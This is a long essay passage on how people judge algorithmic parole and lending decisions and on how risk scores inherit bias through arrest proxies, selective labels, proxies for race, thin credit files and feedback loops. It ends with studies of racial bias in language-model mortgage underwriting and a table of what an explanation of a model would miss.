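*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm fail makes people abandon it. In the first of five experiments, 361 people at a business school's laboratory played admissions officers. They predicted how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates, using facts from each student's application such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

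The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 practice predictions and learned how each student had done. A second made 15 predictions of their own and got the same feedback, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model clearly predicted better than the participants. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, against 0.16 for theirs, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, and betting on themselves $1.38. Yet participants who had watched the model make predictions were significantly less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the others. Seeing their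 own, larger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

Two further experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, used an easier task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. The participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but watching the model still made people less willing to use it, though the effect was smaller. In the larger experiment, confidence in the model fell from about 3.7 to 3.35. The pattern also appeared when 354 people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, so wounded pride can't be the whole explanation.

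High expectations of machines do not seem to fully explain why people resist them. In research by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had no practice expected a model to give 30 of the 50 states exactly the right rank, and it got 6 right. But they were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting about 17 correct ranks when people averaged about 2. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55 percent of those who had watched it bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not. The researchers conclude that people lose faith more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

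People are more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see it fail, and in parole the public would mostly see one kind of failure. When a prisoner whom the model rated as safe commits a murder, newspapers report it. When a harmless prisoner stays in prison because the model rated him as dangerous, nobody finds out that the rating was wrong. The public might therefore turn against a model that made fewer mistakes than the parole board. A state could avoid this by hiding the model's errors, but citizens need to know about those errors to judge whether the state should use the model at all. Because secrecy can produce high acceptance, acceptance is poor evidence that the state is justified in delegating the decision to a model.

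*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) reports three experiments by the same three researchers, in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. Participants were more willing to use the algorithm, despite its imperfections, if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. A parole board would probably accept a score more readily if the board could adjust it, whether or not the adjustments improved its decisions. Reed, the prisoner whose release the score blocks, would gain no control over it.

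### When people prefer the algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer it to human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that an algorithm had produced it, and the others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both were true, since the algorithm was an average.) The researchers then measured how far people moved towards the advice:

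weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. At those averages, a participant whose first guess was 143 pounds would revise it to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small to medium effect.

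People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice when 215 of them predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and, more surprisingly, when 286 predicted how much one stranger would like another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the second result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

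Participants relied on the algorithm even though it was about as opaque to them as a system can be. They learned almost nothing about it except that it was an algorithm. However, they were free to ignore its advice or move only part of the way towards it, whereas a prisoner cannot ignore or partly accept a veto on release.

These results fit the earlier ones better than the labels "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model make forecasts had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster. Logg's team reused the airline task with 403 people and told them nothing about past performance. Of those who chose between the model and another participant, 88 percent preferred the model, compared with only 66 percent of those who chose between the model and their own judgement. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms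 may therefore be people's overconfidence in their own judgement.

Professionals may be especially prone to resisting algorithmic advice. Logg's team asked 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security four questions on subjects such as Brexit and sanctions for cyberattacks. The public gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice. The professionals heavily discounted both, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Judges and parole board members also make forecasts as part of their job and might well behave the same way. But the comparison of accuracy rests on only three forecasts. In one of them, the advice was a 12 percent chance for an event that then happened, so professionals are sometimes right to ignore advice.

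More recent evidence does not settle which label is right. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm divide about equally across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many shifted towards it, and many others did not change their preference.

### Decisions about someone's life or liberty

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked about graver decisions than guessing weights or ranking airports and found much stronger resistance. In their first study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read that either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, then rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5. The human averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations.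 A second study found that people also consider it less acceptable for a machine than for a person to make parole decisions.

Bigman and Gray argue that people think a moral decision requires a mind that can both reason and feel. In their data, the belief that machines lack such a mind statistically explained part of people's objection to machines making moral decisions.

People found it less acceptable for a machine than for a person to make certain medical and military decisions, even when the researchers told them the outcome had been good. This suggests that people don't object only because they expect machines to decide badly, so evidence that a model is accurate probably wouldn't remove the objection by itself. Stressing the machine's expertise weakened the objection, but only when the researchers made the machine's advantage very obvious. Limiting the machine to giving advice also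 weakened it.

Leading people to see the machine as more capable of feeling did not reduce their objections. This counts against part of the theory, because if people object to a machine because it cannot feel, they should object less to one that seems to feel.

Many people outside the laboratory are also wary of parole scores. Purves and Davis, in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, cite a 2018 survey in which 61 percent of black respondents and 49 percent of white respondents thought such systems unfair to people up for parole.

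Lending probably provokes less resistance. A refused loan is rarely a matter of life or death, and people accept computers more readily in jobs they have already seen computers do. Lenders have scored applicants for decades, so a borrower like Ellis, whose bank used software to reject a car loan application, may be annoyed by the refusal but not mind that a computer issued it.

Another complaint is that a score reduces a human being to a percentage, a phrase from the title of a 2018 paper by Binns and colleagues on perceptions of justice. Dietvorst and colleagues collected ratings that help to show what people mean. Participants rated whether the model or the human forecaster was better at various parts of a task, from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). The average ratings for treating each student individually and for detecting exceptions were between about 3.5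 and 3.9 when the task was to predict students' success. Both averages were close to 3 when the task was to rank states, so people saw no human advantage there.

Participants thought that a person would notice what was unusual about another person, and they did not worry that a formula would miss something unusual about Nebraska, so they were not objecting to numbers as such. They may have trusted people too much, since a busy board member can miss an exception as easily as a formula can. But an institution could respond to their worry by giving an official the job of asking whether a prisoner differs from others with the same score.

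Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, report that in research by Binns's team, the way an institution explained an algorithmic decision affected people's sense of justice less than the situation in which it used the algorithm. A prisoner who thinks no machine should decide parole is unlikely to change his mind because the letter explaining the decision is clearer.

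### A hearing and reasons

People care about whether an institution reaches its decisions fairly, which is called procedural justice, as well as whether the decisions themselves are fair. They accept losing more readily if they had a chance to speak and the decision-maker gave them reasons. A 2003 review by Shaw and colleagues, cited in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025), found that people who receive an explanation are more likely to accept a poor outcome, because they think the process was fair.

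Lui and colleagues also draw on a theory of how people judge whether someone has treated them fairly. According to this theory, they ask three questions:

1. Would I have been better off with a different decision?
2. Could the decision-maker have decided differently?
3. Should the decision-maker have decided differently?

Ellis can easily answer the first question, because with the loan Ellis would have a car. But if the bank says only that the estimated chance of default was 13 percent, Ellis cannot answer the other two and may assume the worst. If the bank says it refuses everyone whose card balances exceed 80 percent of their limits, Ellis learns that the clerk had no choice, and can argue about whether the rule is sensible.

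Reed's case shows that a hearing can satisfy the form of procedural justice without its substance. The board listened to Reed, but nothing Reed said could have changed the score. Politeness and a clear explanation of the score would not alter that. Reed might reasonably resent the hearing more than a refusal by post.

People often compare a human hearing with a silent algorithm, which mixes up two differences. Human deciders can be silent too, like the Utah judges who made the first bail decision from an online file. To find out whether people object to the machine or miss the hearing, an experimenter would have to vary them separately:

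| | The person can speak before the decision | The person cannot speak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human decides | An ordinary parole hearing | A judge rules from a file |
| An algorithm decides | An official enters what the person says, and the score can change | A score from recorded facts settles the case |

If ratings of fairness depended mainly on whether people got a real hearing, an institution could solve much of the problem by adding one, and it would matter less whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. If the ratings depended mainly on who decided, adding a hearing would not be enough while an algorithm still made the decision. The findings on parole and driving suggest that the decider matters, and those on procedural justice suggest that the hearing does.

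### British views on refused loans

Lui and colleagues surveyed 62 members of the British public and 37 bank employees about automated credit decisions. All but one of the members of the public who answered thought a bank owes an explanation to customers it refuses, and 65.6 percent considered a legal right to one very important. About 90 percent wanted AI and humans to decide applications together.

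When the researchers asked what an explanation should contain, 83.3 percent chose a full list of the criteria and 81.7 percent chose the bank's concerns about the application. Only 43.3 percent wanted to know what role AI had played. Most of these people were apparently more interested in what was wrong with an application than in how a computer had processed it. That supports the philosophers who say that affected people mainly need a justification.

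The survey was small, and the researchers recruited members of the public through email and social media, so the percentages may not be close to the national figures. They did not specifically recruit people whom a bank had refused. It is easy to agree that strangers deserve an explanation, and the answers don't show how much anyone would give up to get one, such as by accepting a slower decision or a higher interest rate.

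The survey shows no sign of a general revolt against AI in banking. Three-quarters of the public respondents said AI did not affect their trust in banks, 14.7 percent said it increased their trust, and 9.8 percent said it reduced it. These figures are weak evidence that people have become more relaxed since the 2018 survey on parole scores, because the two surveys covered different people and different decisions. The contrast could just as well come from the difference between a loan and a prison sentence.

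### Confidence without better judgement

If people want explanations, giving them seems likely to raise trust, but it may raise trust in bad decisions as much as in good ones. Research on procedural justice gives some reason to suspect this, because people who accept a poor outcome after an explanation may be accepting a mistake.

Belton and colleagues tested whether explanations help people to notice mistakes, in research that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published. They recruited 8,860 adults in the UK and showed each of them five imaginary credit applications, with the applicant's details and the algorithm's decision. Participants imagined that they were the applicant and either accepted the decision or challenged it, and they earned money for right answers. Some of the decisions were wrong, either because the algorithm had used incorrect data or because its rule was faulty. The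 researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four explanations:

- an overview of all the data available to the algorithm
- a statement of which facts mattered to the decision
- parts of both
- parts of both, plus the exact rule that the algorithm had applied

Participants who saw more of the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average they judged them worse. The plain overview of the data worked best overall. It helped people notice faulty rules, such as one that ignored a relevant fact about the applicant, but made them worse at noticing incorrect facts.

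Belton's team offers two possible reasons. A longer explanation gives people more to read, so a wrong entry is easier to miss. People who know the rule may also check only whether the algorithm followed it. For example, a reader who knows that a lender refuses anyone with two late payments might count two and never ask whether it makes sense to ignore that both were five years ago.

Real applicants might do better, since someone like Ellis knows their own salary and would spot a false figure faster than a stranger. They might also do worse, because nobody pays them for a right answer and the bank doesn't warn them that its algorithm can err. Either way, the result casts doubt on judging an explanation by how satisfied people are with it.

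Satisfaction can be very misleading. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 1,000 people, 800 correctly and 200 by mistake. With no explanation, 30 percent of each group complain, so the bank receives 300 complaints, 60 of them justified. The bank then tries two explanations.

| | Complaints about correct refusals | Complaints about mistaken refusals | Total | Mistakes that nobody challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
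| No explanation | 240 | 60 | 300 | 140 |
| A soothing explanation | 80 | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| An informative explanation | 40 | 120 | 160 | 80 |

Both explanations greatly reduce complaints. A manager who counted complaints would choose the soothing explanation, even though it leaves more than twice as many mistakes unchallenged as the informative one. The bank can tell the two apart only by testing whether people challenge the mistaken decisions, as Belton's team did.

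Even a full explanation can leave people angry, because, as Langenbucher notes in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, someone may understand very well how a lender made a decision and still consider it unfair or unlawful. If the decision really is unfair, a good explanation should lower trust in the lender.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is what makes it reasonable. People can trust a swindler or distrust an honest judge. Lawmakers don't always distinguish the two, and Langenbucher observes that the European Union's AI Act is meant to promote "trustworthy" AI but doesn't define the word.

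Purves and Davis do define it for institutions. In their account, a fully trustworthy institution meets three conditions:

1. It is competent at what people depend on it to do.
2. Its rules, incentives and checks reliably lead its staff to do what those people depend on them for.
3. It gives those people adequate reason to believe that the first two conditions hold.

The second condition concerns how the institution is designed, not the character of its staff. In the Rampart scandal in Los Angeles, investigators implicated as many as 70 police officers in crimes that included stealing and selling cocaine from evidence lockers. The department's own inquiry blamed inadequate supervision. Purves and Davis argue that a department with such poor supervision would have been less trustworthy even if no officer had stolen anything.

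Opacity harms the third condition most. Officials who wanted to discriminate could train a model on arrest records that reflect police prejudice, then point out that the model doesn't use race as an input. If outsiders can't examine the data and the model, an honest agency can't show that it isn't doing this. Although it has done nothing wrong, it becomes less trustworthy, especially to black Americans, who already have reasons to suspect the police of discrimination.

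Purves and Davis add that people may not know what part a score plays in a decision, a kind of opacity unrelated to the algorithm's complexity. They report that many defendants are surprised to learn that an algorithm will influence their sentence. A court could fix this immediately by telling defendants how it uses the score.

A critic might reply that outsiders can detect discrimination by comparing results for different groups, without looking inside the model. Purves and Davis answer that results don't show how the system treated people. A model might count leaving school early against prisoners who left because the state had given them bad schools, and so use one injustice to support another. This is a good answer, but an outsider only needs to know that the model uses schooling, and roughly how, to spot this problem.

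Purves and Davis also worry that officials who follow a score may stop developing their own judgement. The institution as a whole could still improve, but they say there is hardly any evidence that the systems work. That criticism fits their main example, software that directs police patrols, better than it fits bail and parole tools, because researchers have tested several of those tools and found modest accuracy.

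The loss of trust matters in practice because the authorities need the public's help. Purves and Davis cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, in which people who saw legal authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law and asked the authorities for help. When trust falls, fewer witnesses come forward, the police solve fewer crimes, and trust falls further. Tyler's findings are correlations between people's answers, so they don't prove that distrust causes disobedience. This cycle also seems less dangerous for a parole board, which depends less on witnesses. However, prisoners who think the score is arbitrary may see little point in taking courses or cooperating with staff.

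Purves and Davis accept that a trustworthy institution could lose legitimacy because citizens distrust it, whatever their reason. Many readers will find this odd, and the experiments on algorithm aversion make it hard to accept without limits. If the public turned against a well-tested model after one notorious mistake, and the state went back to a board that made more mistakes, more prisoners and victims would suffer for the sake of public confidence. Distrust gives a state a strong reason to show its evidence and look for faults it has missed, but a weaker reason to drop a model that passes every check.

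To supply the evidence, Purves and Davis recommend regular audits by outside experts and laws that bar public agencies from buying systems outsiders cannot audit. Agencies could also use prediction to examine their own staff. In 2015 and 2016, the police department in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, worked with researchers on a model to predict which of its officers were at risk of an adverse incident. A parole board could similarly check its members' past refusals for signs of prejudice or carelessness. Prisoners might more readily accept scores from a board that also examined its own members' mistakes.

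## Checking the data for inherited bias

Most of the records behind a risk score come from human decisions, such as whom police stop, whom prosecutors charge, and whom lenders approve. Model builders later treat the results as facts about prisoners and borrowers, so a score can repeat an old prejudice that none of the builders share. An auditor therefore has to ask how each kind of record was created.

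A British medical school provided an unusually clear example of inherited bias in the 1980s, when it developed a program to sort applicants because it had many more than it could admit. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) recounts in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that the school trained the program on its own admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the selectors had done so. A medical journal observed that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

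An auditor can easily check for this mistake by asking whether the model predicts what happened to people or what officials decided about them. A bank that fitted a model to its loan officers' past approvals would repeat the medical school's mistake. Criminal justice tools usually predict later events, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list as rearrest, failure to appear in court or a new conviction. These are better targets, but they also depend on what officials do.

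### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

A proxy is a recorded fact that stands in for something else. No state has a list of everyone who reoffends, so model builders use arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose released prisoners reoffend equally often in two districts, but the police patrol one of them, Westside, much more heavily.

| | Eastside | Westside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released prisoners who reoffend | 20% | 20% |
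| Share of those reoffenders whom police catch | 30% | 60% |
| Released prisoners with a recorded rearrest | 6% | 12% |

An accurate model of rearrest will rate people from Westside as twice as risky as people from Eastside. If a parole board releases only prisoners whose predicted risk of rearrest is below 10 percent, it will release the typical Eastside prisoner and keep the typical Westside one in prison, although they are equally dangerous.

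The usual tests of accuracy won't reveal this bias. The model passes them as well calibrated because police will rearrest about 12 percent of the people who score 12 percent. But the recorded rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of reoffenders that police catch. Eastside's 6 percent could just as well come from 10 percent reoffending and 60 percent detection, and arrest data alone can't show which explanation is right.

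Policing also affects the facts that go into the score. Suppose one person in Eastside and one in Westside each commit three offences, and the police catch each offence with the same chances as above. The Eastside offender has a 34 percent chance of never being caught (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and the Westside offender has a 6 percent chance. The Westside offender is therefore more likely to come before a judge with a criminal record, which adds points to the score.

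To expose the problem, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on where police patrol, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. Comparing types of offence also helps. If Westside has twice as many rearrests for drug possession but about as many for burglaries reported by victims, the difference in drug rearrests probably comes from policing. If the gap is just as wide for burglary, more of it may reflect a difference in offending.

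A state could also have its model predict only arrests for serious violence. This is closer to what a parole board needs to know, but such arrests are rarer, so the estimates would be less precise. Predicting convictions instead would exclude some baseless arrests, but convictions also reflect prosecutors' choices and guilty pleas by people who wanted to get out of jail.

It is hard to say how far arrest data distort real tools. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes Lum and Isaac's warning that police records will probably over-represent the groups and neighbourhoods on which police focus, but this doesn't give the size of the error for any particular tool. Studies that test the tools aren't much help either, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that these studies often pay too little attention to how the recorded outcomes came about.

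Lenders have cleaner data, since a payment either arrives or doesn't, but someone still has to define a bad outcome. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from work, that definition counts against them however well they do the job. A lender that treated every late payment as a failure would similarly mark down borrowers with irregular wages, even those who eventually repay in full. An auditor can test for this by rebuilding the model with a different definition, such as money lost, and checking whose scores change.

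### The people whom nobody released or lent to

The data contain outcomes only for prisoners who were released and applicants who received loans. They do not show whether a prisoner who was kept inside could have been released safely, or whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

It matters most when officials know something that the file leaves out, such as the expressions of remorse and gang tattoos that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. Suppose 1,000 prisoners have identical files, but half have a family ready to take them in. Of those with a family, 10 percent would reoffend, compared with 40 percent of the others. The board asks about family at the interview, then releases 400 prisoners with a family and 100 without. Forty from each group reoffend, which is 80 of the 500 released.

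A model builder who sees only those 500 will conclude that prisoners with this kind of file reoffend 16 percent of the time, but the true rate for all 1,000 is 25 percent. If the state lets the model decide and releases anyone whose predicted risk is below 20 percent, it will release all 1,000, and 250 will reoffend instead of the expected 160.

Selective labels can favor people whom officials treated badly. A board that is prejudiced against a group may release only those members who seem exceptionally safe. Few of them will reoffend, so a model fitted to their records may rate the whole group as safer than it is. But if the board never released anyone of a certain kind, the model's estimate of their risk is a guess based on other people's records.

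When a court assigns cases at random, an auditor can use differences between judges to estimate some of the missing outcomes for detained defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 60 of them, while a lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 800 and police rearrest 120. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the 200 additional releases account for 60 additional rearrests, a rate of 30 percent. The auditor can compare that rate with the model's predictions for defendants whom only the lenient judge would release. The comparison provides no information about the 200 defendants whom both judges would detain.

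Lenders try to fill the gap with "reject inference", which means estimating how many refused applicants would have defaulted. Say a bank approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 350 of them default. It could apply the model fitted to those 7,000 borrowers to the 3,000 it refused. If the model gives them an average chance of default of 15 percent, the bank adds 450 estimated defaults, for a rate of 8 percent across all applicants. Or it could assume that its loan officers had noticed something worrying about the refused applicants and double their figure to 30 percent, which raises the overall rate to 12.5 percent.

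The bank's records fit both answers equally well. Refitting the model to its own guesses adds no information, however sophisticated the method. *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) argues that reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid, can't work reliably without additional information or assumptions.

Real outcomes are better. A refused applicant's credit record may show how they handled a loan from another lender, but this covers only people who found one, perhaps at a higher interest rate that made default more likely. The bank could also randomly approve a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it gains 100 per repaid loan and loses 900 per default. If it approves 150 of these applicants and 20 percent default, it loses 15,000 but learns that the default rate among those it refuses is probably between 14 and 26 percent.

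That may be a reasonable price for a large bank. A parole board can hardly release 150 prisoners it believes to be dangerous to improve its data, since other people would bear the risk. Release data will therefore probably stay more one-sided than lending data.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

The law forbids discrimination on certain traits, such as race and sex. Deleting these traits from the data is a natural precaution, but it may not prevent discrimination, because other facts can act as proxies for them.

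Suppose a bank had 1,000 white and 1,000 black loan applicants with equally good finances, and its loan officers approved 80 percent of the white applicants and 50 percent of the black applicants. Of these applicants, 800 black and 200 white people lived in the north of the city, and the rest lived in the south. The bank then fits a model to the officers' decisions, using postcode but not race. The officers approved 56 percent of northern applicants and 74 percent of southern ones, so the model scores every northern applicant 56 and every southern applicant 74. Black applicants therefore score about 60 on average, and white applicants about 70.

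Deleting race has reduced the gap from 30 points to about 11. It has also lowered the scores of white northerners, whom the officers never treated badly. If the bank adds other facts that differ by race, such as where people shop, the gap will grow back towards 30.

An auditor who knows the applicants' race can check whether postcode is merely a stand-in for it. In this example, officers approved 80 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of black applicants in both halves of the city. Within each group, postcode does not help predict approval, so it works only as a stand-in for race. If it had predicted repayment equally well within each group, it would carry some information of its own. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so auditors often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

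Many facts that help predict an outcome also correlate with race. Age predicts rearrest, and no one seriously proposes that parole boards ignore it. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones, so a tool that adds risk points for youth adds them more often for black defendants. Removing age would make the tool less accurate for everyone.

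Deleting a trait such as sex from the data can even harm the people the deletion is meant to protect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools that ignore sex may overestimate women's risk. Suppose 40 percent of men with a certain record reoffend, but only 25 percent of women, and nine in ten of the people with that record are men. A model that ignores sex would assign everyone with that record a 38.5 percent risk, which is close to the men's actual rate but far above the women's.

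Newer kinds of lending data raise the same problem. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting, the lender's assessment of an applicant, can serve as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Employment is harder to dismiss than postcode because it is obviously connected to the ability to repay.

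However, employment also depends on how other institutions have treated a person. In a September 2026 speech summarised in Orrick's *Fed Governor Barr highlights financial inclusion barriers and entrepreneurship opportunities* (2026), Barr discussed research in which people's likelihood of employment fell by roughly 7 to 26 percent after a first criminal charge. Barr also said that these barriers often fall disproportionately on people of color, and that nearly one in four American jobs requires a government licence. It seems, then, that when a lender considers employment history, decisions by police and prosecutors can affect a loan even if the file never mentions crime. Because a charge isn't a conviction, a borrower with a gap in employment after being charged may have done nothing wrong.

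American law deals with proxies by looking at effects as well as intentions. Barr explained in a 2023 speech for the Federal Reserve that lenders can break fair-lending rules through "disparate treatment", treating an applicant differently because of a prohibited factor, or "disparate impact", which can arise from a neutral policy. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, describes disparate impact as unnecessary and unfair harm to a group when less harmful options are available. The Attorneys General accuse the federal government of undermining protection against it.

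An auditor can test a suspicious input by removing or replacing it, refitting the model, and comparing the new model's accuracy and gap between groups with the original's. If a lender can drop postcode, lose almost no accuracy and approve many more creditworthy black applicants, it has little excuse for keeping postcode in the model. If the loss of accuracy is large, someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up, which can't be determined from the data.

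### Thin files

Some applicants have few entries in their credit record, perhaps because they are young, have recently immigrated or have always paid in cash. Lenders call this a thin file. It can put an applicant at a disadvantage even if nothing in it is false or unfavourable.

A sensible model gives a person's own record less weight when there isn't much of it, and relies more on the average for all applicants. Suppose that average is a 12 percent chance of default. Two applicants have records that point to 5 percent, but one has ten years of history and the other has six months. The model gives the long record a weight of 0.8 and the short one a weight of 0.2:

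- long record: 12 − 0.8 × (12 − 5) = 6.4 percent
- short record: 12 − 0.2 × (12 − 5) = 10.6 percent

With a threshold of 10 percent, the bank lends to the applicant with the long record and refuses the other. Both estimates are reasonable given what the bank knows. But if most applicants with short records belong to one ethnic group, safe borrowers from that group will have trouble getting loans, even from a bank that has never discriminated. If the average chance of default were 8 percent, a short record would instead help risky applicants by pulling their estimates below the threshold.

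In *How Costly Is Noise?*, a study of the American mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups. The difference came mainly from the limited information in these groups' credit files, and much less from how well the scoring model fitted each group. They estimated that equally precise scores for everyone would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. The exact fraction depends on the assumptions of their market simulation, but the findings give good reason to doubt that a better algorithm using the same files would solve the problem.

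An auditor can check for thin files by measuring accuracy separately for each group and each length of credit history. The same check is useful for release decisions. The Public Safety Assessment worked less well for Native Americans than for white people in Pennington County, South Dakota, so it would be worth checking whether the county's records of Native American defendants are less complete.

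The obvious remedy for thin credit files is more data, including the rent and employment records that Barr warned about. In a speech that PYMNTS (2023) reported, Barr said AI could extend credit to people who couldn't otherwise get it, but could also amplify bias in its data or make wrong predictions from incomplete data. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has been more encouraging. FindKnowDo's *Two Fed Views on AI* reports that she said AI can expand credit for lower- and moderate-income consumers, and that banks should choose when and how to innovate.

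Rent records can either help or mislead a lender, because they include different kinds of information. Six years of rent paid on time is good evidence that someone without loans can manage monthly payments. An eviction filing reflects the landlord's choices as well as the tenant's conduct. A lender could test each type of record on applicants with little credit history and keep only the types that help it identify good borrowers it would otherwise refuse.

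### When a refusal damages the record

A decision can change the facts that the next decision depends on. For example, a bank might overestimate Ellis's chance of default and refuse a car loan. Without a car, Ellis can't reach a better-paid job across town and later misses a credit card payment. A similar borrower who got the loan has two years of on-time payments on file. The next lender sees a real difference between the two records but can't tell that the first bank's mistake created it.

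The same can happen after an arrest. The 30-year-old man whom police arrested for shoplifting had 5 points on the Public Safety Assessment, which gave him a score of 4 out of 6 for new arrests. Suppose he waits in jail for his trial, pleads guilty to get it over with and is sentenced to a month. The tool adds two points for an earlier sentence to incarceration, so if police arrest him again and the other facts are the same, he will have 7 points and a score of 5. If he had gone home and won his case instead, he would still score 4.

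Police records can preserve a mistake indefinitely. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes officers who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime and therefore record more crime there. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 offences each, police detect offences in proportion to patrols, and one gets 60 percent of the patrols. That neighbourhood will account for 60 percent of recorded crime. If the police chief uses those records to assign next year's patrols, the split will still be 60 to 40, and each year's figures will seem to support the chief's decision.

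A single year's data can't show whether a refusal worsens the record used in later decisions, so an auditor has to follow people over time. Applicants just above and just below a lender's threshold have nearly the same risk when they apply. If the refused applicants have clearly worse credit records two years later, the refusals probably caused some of the difference. A parole board could compare prisoners just above and just below its threshold in the same way, though it would need many cases and couldn't observe how those still in prison would have behaved outside.

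### Language models as loan officers

Lenders can also inherit bias from outside their own files when they use a large language model, which learns from a vast amount of human writing that includes prejudice as well as financial advice. A lender can ask the model for a recommendation on a loan application without first training it on repayment data. An auditor then has no list of past borrowers to inspect, so the practical check is to change one fact in an application and see whether the recommendation changes.

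Bowen, Price and colleagues tested large language models on real mortgage applications in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate. The gap was widest for applicants with low credit scores and for risky loans, and it appeared in several generations of models from three companies. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and substantially reduced the gap in interest rates.

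In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) also compared simulated mortgage applicants who differed only in race, and again found significant disparities. They then traced how information about race passed through the models' layers and adjusted the internal signals. The adjustments reduced the disparities by 33 percent on average and by up to 70 percent, without making the models worse at the task overall.

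These experiments show that the bias can be large, but their results may not hold for the models lenders can buy today. Companies replace their models every few months, so a bank has to audit the version it uses and repeat the audit after each update. The experiments also stated the applicant's race, which a real application for a car loan would usually omit. A name, an address or a former employer might have the same effect, and an instruction to ignore race might not help if the model responds to those details instead. A bank could test for this by changing one detail at a time.

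### Bias that can be measured

People who favour scores can accept all of this and reply that human decision-makers have inherited the same biases, and that we can at least test a model. The medical school's selectors were turning away women before anyone wrote a program. A parole board reads the same list of convictions as the model, and a loan officer may react to a name without realising it.

An auditor can test a bank's model for bias by proxy by submitting 1,000 applications, then resubmitting them with only the names changed. If approvals fall from 700 to 640, the bank knows the size of the problem within a day and can test a correction the next morning. A loan officer given the same test would notice the repetition and might behave differently.

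The reply is much weaker when the records are wrong. In the two-district example, no experiment on the model would show that Eastside and Westside have the same reoffending rate, because the model uses only arrest data. A parole board relies on the same misleading records, although a member who knows how heavily police patrol Westside might give a minor arrest there less weight. Model builders can make the same correction more consistently, but only if they look for evidence of uneven policing.

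Outsiders also need access before they can measure bias. If a bank tests its model privately and keeps the results secret, only the bank can measure the model's bias. In their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), the Justice Department and other federal agencies warned that opacity often makes it harder for developers, businesses and individuals to know whether a system is fair.

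### What an explanation of the model would miss

Many of these biases arose before anyone built the model, so even a complete and truthful account of how it works reveals only some of them.

| Source of bias | What an explanation would reveal | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest as a proxy for crime | That the model predicts arrest and counts earlier arrests | How many offences police fail to detect in each district |
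| Selective labels | Nothing, unless it describes the training data | How people who were refused would have behaved |
| Proxies for protected traits | That postcode or employment affected the score | Whether the fact predicts anything once race is known |
| Thin files | That the applicant has a short credit history | That the score is less precise for some groups |
| Feedback | That a missed payment or jail sentence counted | That an earlier refusal or detention helped to cause it |
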